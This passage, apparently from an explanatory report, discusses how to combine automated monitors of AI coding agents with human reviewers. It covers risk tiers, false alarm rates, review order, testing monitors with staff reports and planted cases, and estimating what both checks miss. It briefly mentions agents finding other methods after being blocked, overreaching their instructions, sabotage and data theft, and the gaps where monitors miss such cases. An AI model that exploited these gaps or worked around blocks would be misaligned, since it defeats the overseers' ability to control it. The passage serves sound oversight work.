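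Automated monitoring can also shift work to code review. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests. Somebody has to review that extra code, and auto mode doesn't inspect edits inside a project for defects. A developer who assumes the monitor has checked a change may therefore approve code that no monitor has examined.

Anthropic acknowledges this limit. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and in March it said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually examines every action. For most users, who approve nearly everything, the monitor is very likely an improvement.

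### Deciding what reaches a person

These results suggest using software for repetitive screening and people for questions the software can't answer. A company can start by sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it.

| Type of action | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files, or edits that version control can undo | Records them and scans the record later | Review the finished change |
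| Commands that reach outside the project | Checks each one before it runs | Decide only when consent is unclear or the agent keeps hitting blocks |
| Deleting production data, widening access or changing the monitor | Checks it and can veto it | Two people approve it |
| Sending passwords or other secrets outside the company | Always refuses | Do it themselves, if it is ever justified |

Suppose 20 developers have agents that send 100,000 commands a week to the monitor. A false alarm rate of 0.4% produces about 400 mistaken blocks. If the agents find another method in nine out of ten cases, the developers have 40 questions to answer, or two each a week, which is few enough to consider each one carefully. If the number grows to 40 per developer, the company has recreated the approval prompts it wanted to replace, and it should improve the monitor or give agents narrower tasks.

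The right person to ask depends on the question. Only the user can say whether "remove the old branches" was meant to include the shared ones. But if the agent tries to use a colleague's credential to fix a bug, that colleague should decide whether to allow it, because the user wants the bug fixed and so has a reason to say yes. The agent's named owner can handle flags that arise after the work is finished.

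The reviewer should also read a few randomly chosen sessions that the monitor did not flag. Otherwise, nobody would learn what the monitor misses in ordinary work. If she reads 50 a week for a year and finds nothing, she can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1 session in 900 contains misbehaviour she would recognise. This sample is too small to rule out very rare events, but it would reveal a common type of overreach that the monitor had never learned to flag.

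### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

To avoid being primed, the reviewer should first read what the user asked for and note which accounts, files and recipients the task required. She can then look at the exact action and its overall effect in records the agent can't alter. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved the fewest unsafe requests when they had this sort of evidence.

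The human checker should see the agent's explanation and the monitor's reason last. They may well contain something she overlooked, such as an earlier message in which the user gave permission. Nobody has tested this order with AI agents, so the case for it rests mainly on evidence about independent checks in other fields.

For longer sessions, software has to choose what the checker reads, but it should direct her to the original passages rather than give her a summary. Treutlein and colleagues found the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including high scores for behaviour that was merely bizarre. Ranking sessions by their worst moment would preserve that evidence better than ranking them by their average score.

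A reviewer who sees a flag knows that something may be wrong. Mixing the flagged sessions with the randomly chosen ones, without labelling either, would make her judge each case on its evidence. She should also give a reason whenever she dismisses a case, so that a colleague can check a sample of dismissals. Anthropic began to tighten its criteria for dismissing flags after its reviewers wrongly dismissed some.

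### Turning staff reports into tests

Each time an employee refuses an action or reports something odd, the company gains an example for testing the monitor. Anthropic built its set of 52 real cases partly this way. The company should save the full record of the incident but remove anything the employee wrote about it, because those comments would give away the answer. It can then run the record through every monitoring stage. Testing the monitor alone would not have revealed the failure at Anthropic in which the monitor flagged two mass deletions but a later filter dropped them.

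If the monitor misses a reported case, engineers can adjust it, but they need different cases to test the adjustment. Apollo's trial kept one set of attacks secret for this reason. A company with 60 reports could use 30 to improve the monitor and reserve the other 30 for testing. It should also rerun a large set of harmless actions with each test, because a monitor that blocks everything would catch every reported case.

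Staff tend to report misbehaviour that people notice, such as deleted files. Improving a monitor with these reports alone would make it better at catching what people already catch. The company therefore also needs cases of dishonesty that software discovered, and planted examples of kinds of misbehaviour that have never been detected.

### Measuring the layers and their overlap

To find out how well the whole system works, a company has to plant harmless test cases and follow each one to the end. It should record whether the monitor examined and flagged the case, whether the filter passed it on, and whether the reviewer recognised it and anyone acted in time. If the monitor covers 95% of cases and flags 90% of those, the filter passes on 80% of the flagged cases, and the reviewer recognises 85% of the cases they receive, the company catches 58% overall. Improving the filter would then help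 most, but testing the monitor alone would not show this.

A few obvious test cases every day would also confirm that the monitor is running. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends such tests and advises keeping the logs separate from the switch that turns off blocking. Both would have helped expose the eleven-month failure much sooner.

The company should have people and the monitor judge some of the same cases separately, then count what each caught that the other missed, as in the table for the 1,053 commands. If people catch only 5% of what the monitor misses, their time is better spent elsewhere. If they catch 40% of the missed cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions but almost none of the missed attempts to steal data, the company can send them cases where an agent may have exceeded its instructions.

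If people and the monitor make independent mistakes, the same count can be used to estimate how much misbehaviour both checks miss in real work, where nobody knows the total. The estimated total is the number people caught multiplied by the number the monitor caught, divided by the number both caught. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch on one day and seeing what share of the next day's catch has marks.

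For the 1,053 dangerous commands, the formula gives an estimated total of 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978. People and the monitor together caught 943, so a company relying on the estimate would conclude that about 35 had got past both. The actual number was 110, because the commands the monitor missed were also harder for people to spot.
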